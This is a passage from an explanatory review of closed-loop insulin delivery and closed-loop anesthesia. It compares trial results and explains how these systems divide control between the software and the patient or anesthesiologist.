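| 24 adolescents, type 1 | 45% | 32% | Pump and sensor |
| 26 adults, type 2 | 66.3% | 32.3% | Insulin, sensor readings hidden |
| 26 adults on dialysis, type 2 | 52.8% | 37.7% | Insulin, sensor readings hidden |

The figures are time in range. Low glucose was rare in the adult trials. In the adults with type 1 diabetes, for example, glucose was low 0.88% of the time with the closed loop and 0.64% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The only severe hypoglycemia in the three adult trials occurred in a dialysis patient during the closed-loop period, but when the algorithm was not running.

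The largest gain, in type 2 diabetes, is the hardest to interpret. Few of those participants had used a sensor before, and they could not see its readings during the comparison period. Daly and colleagues accept that some of the benefit may have come from the sensor alone. The Cambridge group has planned a trial that would correct this by giving both arms a working sensor. The protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, calls for 244 adults with type 2 diabetes and 26 weeks of treatment.

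In the type 1 trials, both groups had sensors, but participants used a faster-acting insulin during the closed-loop periods. More importantly, the comparison was with manual treatment, so the trials show that people with high glucose do better with a fully closed loop than with manual dosing, but not whether they would do even better with a hybrid.

A rough comparison with the English pilot suggests that the Cambridge adults might have spent more time in range with a hybrid system. The pilot's patients had a similar HbA1c and started at 34% of time in range, close to the 36% in the Cambridge comparison period. They reached 62% with a hybrid system, while the Cambridge adults reached 50% without announcing meals. The groups differed in too many other ways to treat the 12-point gap as an estimate of the difference between the systems, but it is a reason to test the two designs against each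 other in people who often miss boluses.

### What users of a fully closed loop still controlled

The Cambridge participants gave up mealtime dosing, but they could still choose their glucose target and use Boost and Ease-off, as CamAPS FX users can (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024, *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*). The app also had a bolus calculator, which participants learned to use for safety. One man adjusted his target until he had only occasional lows and settled on about 117 mg/dL.

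Eleven adults gave interviews after the trial. Several had worried about handing over control, even when their own glucose control was poor. "You don't want to give that control up," one said. All of them came to trust the system within the eight weeks, usually after checking it for a few days or a couple of weeks.

Kadiyala and colleagues interviewed twelve adolescents, who used Boost two or three times a week, usually for half an hour to an hour, when their glucose stayed high. Three of them thought the system responded too slowly to high glucose. The adolescents often expressed relief at not having to count carbohydrates or bolus, but questionnaires showed no significant reduction in diabetes distress. With so few participants, the questionnaires could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

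Going back to manual treatment was harder, and some adults struggled to resume carbohydrate counting. The adolescents took from a few days to two weeks to readjust, and many had erratic glucose in the meantime because they forgot to bolus. Eight weeks without mealtime dosing had weakened the habit, so users may be out of practice when a sensor or pump fails.

### Trials that remove only the announcement

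The Swiss and Qatari trials kept the software the same and changed only how participants described a meal. Two trials of AndroidAPS removed the meal announcement.

In the larger one, CLOSE-IT, adults with type 1 diabetes used AndroidAPS with meal announcements for 12 weeks. Researchers then randomly assigned them to either keep announcing meals or stop, and followed both groups for another 12 weeks. In preliminary results from Lal and colleagues, time in range at the end was 69% in the group that kept announcing and 66% in the group that stopped. After adjustment, the difference was −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 1.7), which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

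That criterion was fairly generous. The interval allows for a loss of 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half a day, and CLOSE-IT would have failed the 5-point limit that Laesser and colleagues set. The best estimate is still a small loss, and it comes from 12 weeks of ordinary life. Participants who stopped announcing meals didn't eat significantly more or less carbohydrate than the others. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose glucose would have been easier for the software to control.

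The other trial, Pancreas4ALL, took place at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents used a locked version of the software for three days under each of three conditions, in random order: carbohydrate counting, simple meal announcements and no announcements. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. The trial was short, sheltered and too small to detect modest differences.

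MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, which makes meal announcements optional, has been tested in only one small trial so far. Bellini reports that 24 adults with type 1 diabetes announced every meal for three weeks, no meals for the next three, and meals of their choice for the last three. Time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7% in those three phases, respectively. Participants spent only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time below 54 mg/dL in each phase, and there were no serious adverse events related to the device.

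Dropping the announcements was associated with a loss of 8.5 points, or about two hours a day. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so anything else that changed over the nine weeks could also have affected the result. Participants might have become less careful once the novelty wore off, which would exaggerate the loss. They might also have got used to the system, or the algorithm might have adapted to them, which would hide some of the loss. Glucose control partly recovered in the third phase, when people were free to make announcements, which suggests that announcing helps. Randomizing the order of the phases would have made this evidence much stronger.

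The participants' diabetes was also unusually well controlled. Their average HbA1c was 6.9%, and they had already been spending about 83% of the time in range on the 780G. With full announcements, Vivera did about as well as the 780G. Bellini concludes that the advance is Vivera's performance without announcements. That is plausible, but the participants did not try the 780G without announcements, so the trial can't show how large the advance is. The trial also did not include people who forget boluses and have a high HbA1c, who need such a system most.

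| Trial | Patient does less | Patient does more | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laesser and colleagues | Meal-size icons: 69.9% | Counting: 70.7% | Yes |
| 780G in adolescents | Fixed amounts: 73.5% | Counting: 80.3% | Yes |
| CLOSE-IT | No announcements: 66% | Announcements: 69% | Yes |
| Vivera | No announcements: 73.8% | Announcements: 82.3% | No |

The patient's work improves the result in every row, by anywhere from under 1 point to more than 8. Adding automation to a pump and sensor usually improves it by around 10. The losses without the patient's work were largest in the two groups that did best when they gave the system full information. That makes sense if accurate information helps more than careless information, but both groups used MiniMed algorithms, so the software could be the reason instead.

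*The CRUMB study* tried to compare two commercial algorithms directly. Twenty people aged 11 to 18, who used either the 780G or a Tandem pump, ate breakfasts containing 30 grams of carbohydrate with and without announcing them. After unannounced breakfasts, the 780G users had lower glucose peaks. Glucose rose more in the first two hours after announced breakfasts than after unannounced ones, the opposite of what an announcement should achieve. This unexpected result and the small sample make the pilot a poor guide to the benefit of announcing meals.

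These trials all concern one power, announcing meals. None randomized people to keep or lose the ability to choose a glucose target, use Boost mode or make manual corrections, so the effect of those powers on glucose remains largely unknown.

### The 2026 definition of a fully closed loop

Lal and colleagues note that some people in the field use "fully closed loop" for any system that works without meal announcements or manual boluses, others only for one that needs no input at all, and still others only for one without any human oversight. Under the first, loosest definition, a system that requires users to announce exercise would count.

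In October 2026, researchers led by Brynn Marks of Breakthrough T1D, a research charity formerly called JDRF, published a roadmap with a stricter definition of a fully closed-loop system. According to a second article by Bellini, such a system must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. It may use any technology, including additional hormones or drugs and artificial intelligence, as long as it meets the same standards for results.

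The main standard is time in tight range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 140 mg/dL. The authors prefer it to ordinary time in range because newer evidence links it more closely to damage in small blood vessels. Every class also requires glucose to be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time.

| Class | Time in tight range | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | – |
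| 2 | Over 70% | – |
| 1 | Over 90% | – |
| 1a | Over 90% | No time below 54 mg/dL in a standard 30-minute exercise test |

The definition rules out mandatory meal announcements but allows optional ones. If a system reaches the threshold only when its user announces meals, its results depend on the user's memory, and the user still carries the burden that the roadmap aims to reduce. Optional announcements create no such dependence, because the system has to meet the threshold without them. A user who wants tighter control can still tell the system about a large meal, as the Vivera participants could in their final phase.

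A system cannot qualify on glucose results alone. Trials must enroll representative participants and use validated questionnaires. People who start with high distress or poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, and those already doing well must not get worse. These requirements are meant to stop developers from qualifying a system by testing it only on highly engaged volunteers who eat little carbohydrate.

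No system described here clearly meets the definition yet. Bellini equates the Class 3 threshold with roughly 70% ordinary time in range. Vivera's 73.8% without announcements would meet that threshold, but its participants had well-controlled diabetes and were not very representative. The Cambridge adults and adolescents reached only 50% and 45%. AndroidAPS came close in CLOSE-IT, with 66%, but Lal and colleagues explain that its users still need to report exercise and illness, so it would also fail the rule on activity.

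### Neural networks and meal detection

Software can replace meal announcements only if it quickly recognizes a meal from the rise in glucose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that detect or compensate for unannounced meals. Some of these algorithms follow fixed rules and others use machine learning. Researchers tested some of them only on simulated patients.

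*Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, a review of randomized trials, includes a trial that measured glucose in the four hours after lunch. Participants spent 20.5% of that time in the target range with an ordinary pump, 25.0% with a closed loop and 40.9% with a closed loop that also detected meals. Meal detection significantly reduced the time with high glucose compared with the closed loop alone, though the gain in time in range could have been due to chance. Even with detection, glucose was high for more than half of the four hours, as insulin given after the sensor shows a meal lags behind the food.

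Closed-loop insulin delivery can work without announcements even if it doesn't use machine learning. Lal and colleagues point out that people with diabetes first stopped making announcements in daily life with open-source software that used no machine learning. The software gives small boluses as soon as glucose starts to climb and cuts delivery when the rise stops.

According to Bellini, some controllers based on neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, are nevertheless now in phase 3 trials, and they need neither a second hormone nor an additional drug. It remains uncertain how quickly they adapt to day-to-day changes in a person's activity. If a system adapts too slowly, its users would have to announce exercise, and it would no longer count as fully closed under the roadmap.

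## How closed-loop anesthesia works and what the anesthesiologist controls

General anesthesia is harder to measure than glucose, which is a single substance that a sensor can track. Anesthesia combines several effects, and no monitor measures all of them. Most closed-loop systems therefore automate one or two drugs and leave the rest to the anesthesiologist.

### The parts of anesthesia and their sensors

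General anesthesia usually combines a hypnotic drug, such as propofol, to keep the patient unconscious, and an opioid, such as remifentanil, to dampen the body's response to surgical pain. Many operations also require a muscle relaxant, which paralyzes the patient so that the anesthesiologist can insert a breathing tube and the surgeon can work on a still body.

Muscle relaxation is the easiest part of anesthesia to measure. A monitor sends short electrical pulses to a nerve and counts how many times the thumb twitches. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) tested the CONCERT-CL system in three Chinese hospitals. The system has a separate loop that uses the twitch count to dose the relaxant rocuronium.

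Monitors estimate unconsciousness indirectly, from the brain's electrical activity. Pain control has no reliable measure, according to Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*. Anesthesiologists judge the opioid dose largely from heart rate and blood pressure, which are imperfect guides because blood loss and many drugs also change them.

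### The bispectral index

The bispectral index (BIS) comes from electrodes on the forehead. A score of 100 means fully awake, 0 means no electrical activity, and 40 to 60 is the usual range for surgery. The FDA approved the monitor in 1996, according to *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram*.

*Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* describes how the software removes interference and then extracts several features of the signal. One feature compares fast activity (30 to 47 Hz) with slower activity (11 to 20 Hz). Another depends on how waves of different frequencies line up in time. A third is the share of the past minute in which the signal was flat, a sign of very deep anesthesia. The manufacturer keeps the exact weighting of these features secret and updates the algorithm from time to time, so a controller tuned with one version may behave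 differently with another.

The score lags behind changes in the brain's state. To measure this delay, researchers splice together recordings from awake and anesthetized patients, so that the recorded state changes instantly, and play them into a monitor. Zanner, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Time delay of the qCON monitor and its performance during state transitions*, report that the BIS takes about 25 seconds to register a change from adequate anesthesia to wakefulness or light sedation, and about as long in the other direction. A poor signal may lengthen the delay. *A novel empirical wavelet SODP and spectral entropy based index* describes a patient in whom the BIS trailed another index by almost four minutes while signal quality was low. The researchers had developed the other index themselves and selected individual cases, so the example shows that such a delay can happen but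 not how often it does.

Brain monitors are also weakest at the moment of waking. Zanner and colleagues played recordings from 40 patients into the qCON, a competitor of the BIS, and compared its scores 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after patients began to respond to commands. The monitor ranked the two moments correctly only 61% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The monitor's delay explains part of this, and the result improved to 76% when the scores were taken 60 seconds before and after. Zanner and colleagues cite other studies in which the BIS did rather poorly in similar conditions.

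Several influences can shift the score without any matching change in the depth of anesthesia:

| Influence | Effect on the score | Likely response of a propofol loop |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activity in the face | Raises it | Too much propofol |
| Ketamine, a drug that also relieves pain | Raises it | Too much propofol |
| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Makes it unreliable | Unpredictable |
| Muscle relaxant in an awake or lightly sedated patient | Can lower it | Too little propofol |

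*Neuromonitoring depth of anesthesia and its association with postoperative delirium* describes the first three. Signals from the heart, eye movements and mains electricity can also interfere, and *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* adds patient-warming machines. That study looked at suxamethonium, a relaxant that makes muscles twitch briefly before it paralyzes them. The resulting jump in the score can come just as the anesthesiologist is about to insert the breathing tube, and may suggest that the patient is waking.

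The evidence on whether muscle activity affects the BIS is mixed. In *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, a randomized trial, muscle activity affected the BIS in awake and sedated patients. Under general anesthesia, muscle activity rose after researchers reversed the muscle relaxant, but the BIS did not change. This is reassuring for most of an operation, but less so when a patient is becoming too lightly anesthetized and an accurate BIS matters most.

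Too much propofol is easier for the anesthesiologist to catch than too little, because it usually lowers blood pressure. If the score is falsely low while a paralyzed patient is waking up, the loop may withhold propofol. The patient can't move or speak, so heart rate and blood pressure may be the only warning.

### Target-controlled infusion

Many anesthesiologists already use a computer to give propofol without closing the loop. In target-controlled infusion, they choose a concentration in the blood or brain, and the pump works out how to reach it. *Schnider and Eleveld Models for Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion Anesthesia* explains that the pump uses a drug model derived from a population, along with the patient's age, sex, height and weight, to calculate a first bolus and then a changing infusion rate. Once the drug has spread through the body, the calculation becomes simple:

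infusion rate = clearance × target concentration

Clearance is the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each minute. If the model's clearance for a patient is 1.8 liters a minute, the pump must deliver 5.4 mg of propofol a minute to hold the concentration at 3 µg/mL (3 mg per liter). If the patient's actual clearance is only 1.2 liters a minute, the concentration will drift up to 4.5 µg/mL while the screen still shows 3, because the pump calculates the concentration rather than measuring it.

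Even if the drug concentration matched the target exactly, its effect would still be uncertain, because patients differ in how deeply a given concentration anesthetizes them. The anesthesiologist handles uncertainty about both the concentration and its effect by watching the patient and changing the target, and a closed loop does the same using the BIS.

The choice of model also affects the dose. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review, finds that no model is best for every patient. The Eleveld model, one of the most widely validated, has a setting for whether the patient is also receiving other drugs, usually opioids. Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model in Opioid-Sparing and Opioid-Free Anaesthesia* that turning this setting on lowers the model's estimate of how quickly the body removes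 propofol. They find it less clear which setting to use when the anesthesiologist replaces opioids with drugs such as ketamine, so the choice requires clinical judgment.

*Target-Controlled Infusions* (2016) reported that regulators had approved the method around the world except in the United States.

### One cycle of a propofol loop

*Accuracy of closed-loop and open-loop propofol delivery systems by bispectral index monitoring* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that adds closed-loop bispectral index (BIS) control to target-controlled infusion. The pump has its own BIS monitor and averages the score every 5 seconds. Every 15 seconds, the controller may change the pump's target propofol concentration. The researchers chose 15 seconds because propofol takes time to affect the score.

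In the example below, the patient has been stable at a BIS of 50 with a concentration of 3.00 µg/mL, and the surgeon has just made the first cut. The control rule and drug figures are illustrative.

1. The latest 5-second average is 62.
2. The controller subtracts the target of 50, which gives an error of 12 points.
3. It raises the target concentration by 0.02 µg/mL for each point, from 3.00 to 3.24.
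4. The drug model converts this into a pump rate. Raising the concentration in 15 liters of blood and nearby tissue takes 3.6 mg of propofol, and holding it there takes about 5.8 mg a minute.
5. The pump delivers both over the next 15 seconds, at a rate of about 20 mg a minute. The controller then reads the score again.

The next cycles might go like this:

| Seconds after first reading | BIS | Error | New target concentration |
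|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | +12 | 3.24 µg/mL |
| 15 | 64 | +14 | 3.52 µg/mL |
| 30 | 60 | +10 | 3.72 µg/mL |
| 45 | 54 | +4 | 3.80 µg/mL |
| 60 | 48 | −2 | 3.76 µg/mL |
| 75 | 44 | −6 | 3.64 µg/mL |

This rule amounts to the integral term of the general control formula. It keeps adding propofol as long as the score is above 50, even though the score lags the brain's state by about 25 seconds and the latest propofol has not yet had its full effect. By the time the score is back near the target, the propofol concentration is about a quarter higher than before the cut, so the patient becomes more deeply anesthetized than intended. A gentler rule would overshoot less but leave the patient lightly anesthetized for longer.

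Designers handle the delays in different ways. CONCERT-CL bases its changes on a three-minute average of the BIS, so that a brief disturbance does not alter the dose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging may make the system slow to adjust. According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, the algorithm in an Indian system called CLADS accounts for how long the monitor takes to average the signal and how long propofol takes to reach its peak effect, as well as how far the score is from 50 and how long the infusion has been running.

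The system that Xie and colleagues tested also has a maximum rate, 1,200 mL of 1% propofol an hour. That is about 25 times what their closed-loop patients needed on average once asleep, so it permits a fast start but does little to prevent an overdose later. At the maximum rate, the pump would deliver 50 mg between adjustments. An insulin pump capped at four times the basal rate has a much tighter limit, which makes sense because its user may be asleep. The anesthesia system depends more on the clinician in the room to notice a wrong dose.

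### Systems that control two drugs

A loop that controls only propofol responds to every rise in the BIS with more propofol, even when the patient needs more pain relief. Two-drug systems also adjust an opioid, but they still have only one measurement, so someone has to decide how to divide the response between the two drugs.

ACTIVA, the Italian system that Schiavo and colleagues tested, leaves that decision to the anesthesiologist. A PID controller calculates the propofol rate from the BIS, and the remifentanil rate follows from a ratio:

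remifentanil (µg per second) = ratio × propofol (mg per second)

The anesthesiologist sets the ratio of remifentanil to propofol, which can be changed during surgery between 0.5 and 15, and the controller adjusts the amount of both drugs within that ratio. At a ratio of 2, a patient receiving 6 mg of propofol a minute would also get 12 µg of remifentanil a minute. If the anesthesiologist expects a painful stage and doubles the ratio, remifentanil rises at once to 24 µg a minute. If the extra opioid lowers the BIS, the controller will reduce the propofol. Reducing propofol to 5 mg a minute would also lower remifentanil to 20 µg a minute.

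Other designs divide the decision differently:

| System | How it doses propofol | Who decides the remifentanil dose |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | From the BIS | The anesthesiologist sets the rate |
| CONCERT-CL | From the BIS | The anesthesiologist sets the concentration |
| ACTIVA | From the BIS | The controller, at the anesthesiologist's ratio |
| Dual-Loop | From the BIS | The controller, by built-in rules |
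| iControl-RP | From a similar brain index | The anesthesiologist chooses a baseline rate |

ACTIVA makes the balance easier to see and change than Dual-Loop does. However, all 139 patients in the study by Schiavo and colleagues had a fixed ratio of 2 throughout surgery, so the study tested the automatic part of the design but not whether anesthesiologists can use the adjustable ratio well. The reported doses also don't quite fit a ratio of 2. At the start of anesthesia, the median patient received 1.90 mg of propofol and 2.16 µg of remifentanil per kilogram, a ratio of about 1.1. During the rest of the operation, the ratio was about 1.5. A speed limit on the remifentanil pump could explain the first figure, in which case the limit would have partly overridden the chosen balance.

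Linking the drugs also has drawbacks. If interference raises the BIS, the patient gets too much of both. The loop also doesn't respond to pain that raises blood pressure without raising the BIS. *Remifentanil Alleviates Propofol-Induced Burst Suppression without Affecting Bispectral Index in Female Patients* notes that studies disagree about whether remifentanil itself changes the BIS. The BIS is therefore a doubtful guide to how much opioid a patient needs.

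### Separate loops for anesthesia, fluids and ventilation

Closed loops can also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure (*Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*). To automate more of the anesthesiologist's work, a system can run several loops at once, each with its own sensor and target. One might adjust propofol based on the BIS, another might give fluid based on blood flow or blood pressure, and a third might set the ventilator based on exhaled carbon dioxide.

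Separate loops are easier to test, and the anesthesiologist can switch one off and keep the others. But the loops all act on the same body. If interference raises the BIS, the first loop may give too much propofol, which lowers blood pressure. The second loop then gives fluid the patient doesn't need. The BIS and blood pressure may both stay on target while the patient receives too much propofol and fluid. Someone who looks at the doses as well as the targets could notice this, so a display for several loops should show how much each one is giving.

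Muscle relaxation is simpler to control with a separate loop because the sensor directly measures the drug's effect on the muscle. In CONCERT-CL, the propofol and rocuronium loops run together, and the anesthesiologist still controls the remifentanil.

### The division of tasks during an operation

The system tested by Xie and colleagues shows how the work divides when the loop controls only propofol.

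| Stage | Controller | Anesthesiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | – | Enters age, sex, height and weight; chooses the BIS target; places the sensor |
| Going to sleep | Infuses propofol | Gives an opioid, starts the propofol, gives the relaxant, inserts the breathing tube |
| Surgery | Adjusts propofol | Adjusts the opioid, repeats the relaxant, treats blood pressure, watches the patient |
| Waking | – | Stops the drugs, decides when to remove the tube |

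The choice of target affects the patient's safety. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* notes that anesthesia can depress the circulation and delay waking if it is too deep, and can let the patient become aware if it is too light. An anesthesiologist may reasonably want a different target for a frail patient with low blood pressure than for a healthy one, and the controller will adjust the infusion to reach whichever target is set.

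Drugs that the closed-loop system doesn't control can affect how well it works. Xie and colleagues gave repeated doses of a muscle relaxant partly because movement could raise the BIS and cause the system to give unwanted propofol. But with the relaxant, the anesthesiologist can no longer rely on movement as a sign that the patient is waking. An anesthesiologist who adds ketamine for pain also needs to remember that the controller may respond to ketamine's effect on the BIS as if anesthesia had become lighter.

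In manual mode, the system works as a target-controlled infusion pump, so whoever takes over chooses a concentration and doesn't have to calculate pump rates. In the CONCERT-CL trial, anesthesiologists could also give drugs by hand or switch to manual infusion whenever they thought it necessary. Taking over is easier than with an insulin pump because the person taking over already controls most of the anesthetic and has been watching its effects.

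The anesthesiologist can also act ahead of surgical events, for example by giving more opioid before the first cut. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't do this, and suggest it as one reason experienced anesthesiologists adjusting propofol by hand kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for almost as much of the time as the system did. A button for announcing an incision would be similar to the meal announcement on an insulin pump. The descriptions of the five systems compared above don't mention such a button, although raising the ratio on ACTIVA could serve a similar purpose.

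Even experienced staff need training for these tasks. Before the trial by Xie and colleagues, anesthesiologists spent a month learning the system and had to complete at least ten successful closed-loop cases.

### Gas machines that hold an exhaled concentration

Many patients stay asleep by breathing an anesthetic gas, such as sevoflurane, instead of receiving propofol. The anesthesia machine recycles part of the gas they breathe out, which saves anesthetic. But when little fresh gas flows in, the concentration the patient breathes can differ considerably from the machine's setting, so the anesthesiologist has to keep correcting the settings as the patient's body takes up the drug.

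GE Healthcare's Et Control software automates those corrections. The anesthesiologist sets target concentrations of oxygen and anesthetic in the exhaled gas, and the machine measures both with every breath and adjusts the mixture and flow of fresh gas. The FDA approved the software on March 17, 2022, for patients aged 18 and older (FDA's *Et Control*). It belongs to Class 3, the FDA's highest risk class. In June 2026, it was still the only approved device in its product category, according to Innolitics' *QSF · Software Option For Anesthesia Gas Machine*. When the FDA approved it, the software was already on sale in 101 countries, and clinicians outside the US had been using it since 2010.

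According to the FDA's safety summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Et Control*, the software won't start unless it detects a compatible gas sensor, and it checks for leaks and for errors in the sensor's readings. It can also leave automated mode on its own or switch to a fallback mode with increased gas flow. With more fresh gas, the patient breathes less recycled gas and gets a mixture closer to what the machine is set to deliver, so the anesthesiologist can control it by hand more easily.

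Getinge, a Swedish manufacturer, offers a similar function on its Flow anesthesia machines. Getinge's *Automatic Gas Control (AGC)* explains that users choose the oxygen level in the inhaled gas, the anesthetic level in the exhaled gas and how quickly the anesthetic should reach its target. The machine displays when the anesthetic is predicted to reach that target, which helps users time a change for an incision. The function's availability depends on regulatory approval in each country.

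These machines automate a narrower task than a BIS loop. As in target-controlled infusion, the anesthesiologist chooses an anesthetic concentration, but the machine measures the concentration instead of calculating it. It does not measure how deeply the patient is asleep, so if the patient starts to wake at the chosen concentration, the machine keeps that concentration until someone changes it. Its sensor is much better than a BIS loop's because exhaled gas is easier to measure than consciousness, which probably helps explain why automatic gas control has spread further than automatic propofol delivery.

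Some users of Et Control reported that it performed poorly when the breathing circuit leaked and that it was difficult to change from one anesthetic gas to another during surgery, though anesthesiologists rarely need to do that. Their reports come from a user survey mentioned in *End-tidal Control software for use with Aisys closed circuit anaesthesia systems*, a briefing by NICE, the UK's health technology assessor.

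### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. For anesthesia, the actions are doses, and the reward might be highest when the BIS stays close to its target. Developers can train such a controller on simulated patients, since trial and error on real ones would mean giving some of them bad doses. They must also decide how heavily the reward should penalize excess propofol or low blood pressure, so they make some of the clinical judgments before any anesthesiologist uses the system.

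This approach remains experimental. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a study by Moore and colleagues in which a reinforcement-learning controller gave propofol to healthy volunteers with more accurate and steadier control than a conventional technique. The volunteers were not having surgery, so the study did not test how the controller handles bleeding or reactions to an incision, which make control harder.

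A trial registered in 2013 was intended to test a reinforcement-learning controller guided by the BIS during anesthesia with propofol, sufentanil and ketamine (*Evaluation of Closed-loop TIVA Propofol, Sufentanil and Ketamine Guided by BIS Monitor* (2013)). The registration includes no results. Ketamine would have made the test demanding, because the controller would have needed to distinguish the drug's effect on the BIS score from a patient waking up.

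More recent work extends the method to several drugs. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) argues that controlling a single anesthetic does not meet clinical needs, and proposes using learning programs that work together. Such a controller could learn to balance the hypnotic and the opioid, which ACTIVA leaves to the anesthesiologist. But developers have no reliable measure of pain, so they cannot directly reward the software for getting that balance right.

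## Trials of closed-loop anesthesia and how often clinicians intervened

In randomized trials, closed-loop systems usually keep the bispectral index (BIS) closer to its target than anesthesiologists do by hand. It is less clear whether patients fare better, and few researchers have reported how often the anesthesiologist stepped in.

### Seventeen trials combined

A meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports a 17.6% increase in the time the BIS stayed within 10 points of its target under closed-loop control. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts this at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation, so the 17.6% must be in percentage points.

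Almost all of the gain came from less time in overly deep anesthesia. Time with a BIS below 40 fell by 17.2%, while time above 60, when a patient may be too lightly anesthetized, did not differ. Anesthesiologists could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner on average. Both groups received about the same amount of propofol and needed drugs to raise their blood pressure about equally often.

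Neither account gives confidence intervals, a measure of how much the trials disagreed or a rating of certainty. Earlier reviews that did so give reason for caution. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia*, a 2017 meta-analysis, found that the typical distance between the BIS and its target was smaller with a closed loop, by 5.8% of the target value (confidence interval 3.2% to 8.5%), or about 3 points on the BIS scale when the target is 50. The trials disagreed widely. Their I² was 90%, which means that chance explains only about a tenth of the variation between their results, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

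*Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, covered trials published up to November 2022, including trials of blood pressure drugs and muscle relaxants. Recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes shorter with closed loops (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1). Spataru and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low for most outcomes, and they still describe the technology as a research tool whose balance of risk and benefit is uncertain.

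### What the comparison groups were aiming for

Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups, because a closed loop looks better when the clinicians it is compared with perform poorly or aim for a different target.

*Titration of propofol for anesthetic induction and maintenance* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) reported one of the larger early trials, with 164 patients at several hospitals. The CONCERT-CL trial, which Liu and colleagues ran in China under a different lead researcher, enrolled 180. In both trials, anesthesiologists in the comparison group used target-controlled infusion and aimed for the same BIS range as the controller. The ACTIVA study had no comparison group.

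| Study | BIS target | Time at 40–60, closed loop | Time at 40–60, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 trial | 50 while going to sleep, then 40–60 | 89% | 70% |
| CONCERT-CL | About 50, within 40–60 | 84% | 80% |
| ACTIVA | 50 | 79% (median) | – |

The controller's advantage over manual control was 19 percentage points in the first trial and 4 in the second. The manual groups differed by 10 points and the controllers by 5, so much of the difference between the trials comes from how well the anesthesiologists did. CONCERT-CL allowed only experienced anesthesiologists to take part. Experienced staff also nearly matched the controller in the trial by Xie and colleagues.

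Other outcomes in the 2006 trial also favored the closed loop. The BIS was below 40 for 8% of the time with the closed loop and 26% with manual control, and patients were ready to have the breathing tube removed after 7 minutes instead of 10. Patients took 49 seconds longer to fall asleep with the closed loop but needed less propofol to do so.

In CONCERT-CL, the differences in time spent in deep anesthesia (12% versus 15%) and time to waking (8.9 versus 9.2 minutes) could both be due to chance. The average BIS was 47.6 in both groups, so the controller didn't make anesthesia lighter overall, but patients' individual averages varied less with it.

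Schiavo and colleagues compared ACTIVA with published results from two other automated systems, Dual-Loop and iControl-RP, and concluded that it compared favorably. ACTIVA put patients to sleep in less than half the time the others took, but it had the lowest time in range, at 79% against 85% and 88%. The Dual-Loop figure comes from a randomized trial in which, according to HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective*, the controller held the BIS better than manual administration did. Similar numbers don't show that ACTIVA has the same advantage. Anesthesiologists adjusting propofol by hand in CONCERT-CL also reached about 80%. The ACTIVA study doesn't show whether the system is better than manual control, and the comparison with CONCERT-CL can't settle this because the patients had different operations.

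Clinicians may not aim exactly for the target they are given. *A randomized controlled trial demonstrates that a novel closed-loop propofol system performs* (Hemmerling, Charabati and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of 40 patients in which both groups had a BIS target of 45. The typical reading was 1% below target with the closed loop and 11% below, or about 40, with manual control. Medical Dialogues attributes this kind of result to anesthesiologists' fear of awareness, in which a patient wakes during surgery and remembers it. Waking during surgery is much worse than waking slowly afterward, so an anesthesiologist may prefer to leave a margin. A trial that scores distance from the target counts that margin as an error, whether or not it was good judgment.

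By contrast, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, which randomized 120 children, found that the closed loop reduced the time in light anesthesia. Fear of awareness therefore can't explain every difference between controllers and clinicians.

An older trial, *Comparison of closed-loop controlled administration of propofol using Bispectral Index* (2001), instead compared closed-loop control with anesthesiologists who gave propofol according to circulation and bodily signs, without following the BIS. Scoring these anesthesiologists on the BIS would be unfair because they weren't trying to control it. But the comparison resembles the choice facing a hospital that doesn't routinely use BIS monitoring.

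### Overrides, exits and manual adjustments

Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) report the most informative override count in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*. They randomly assigned 90 patients aged 60 and over in Brussels to manual care or to three separate closed loops, one each for anesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation.

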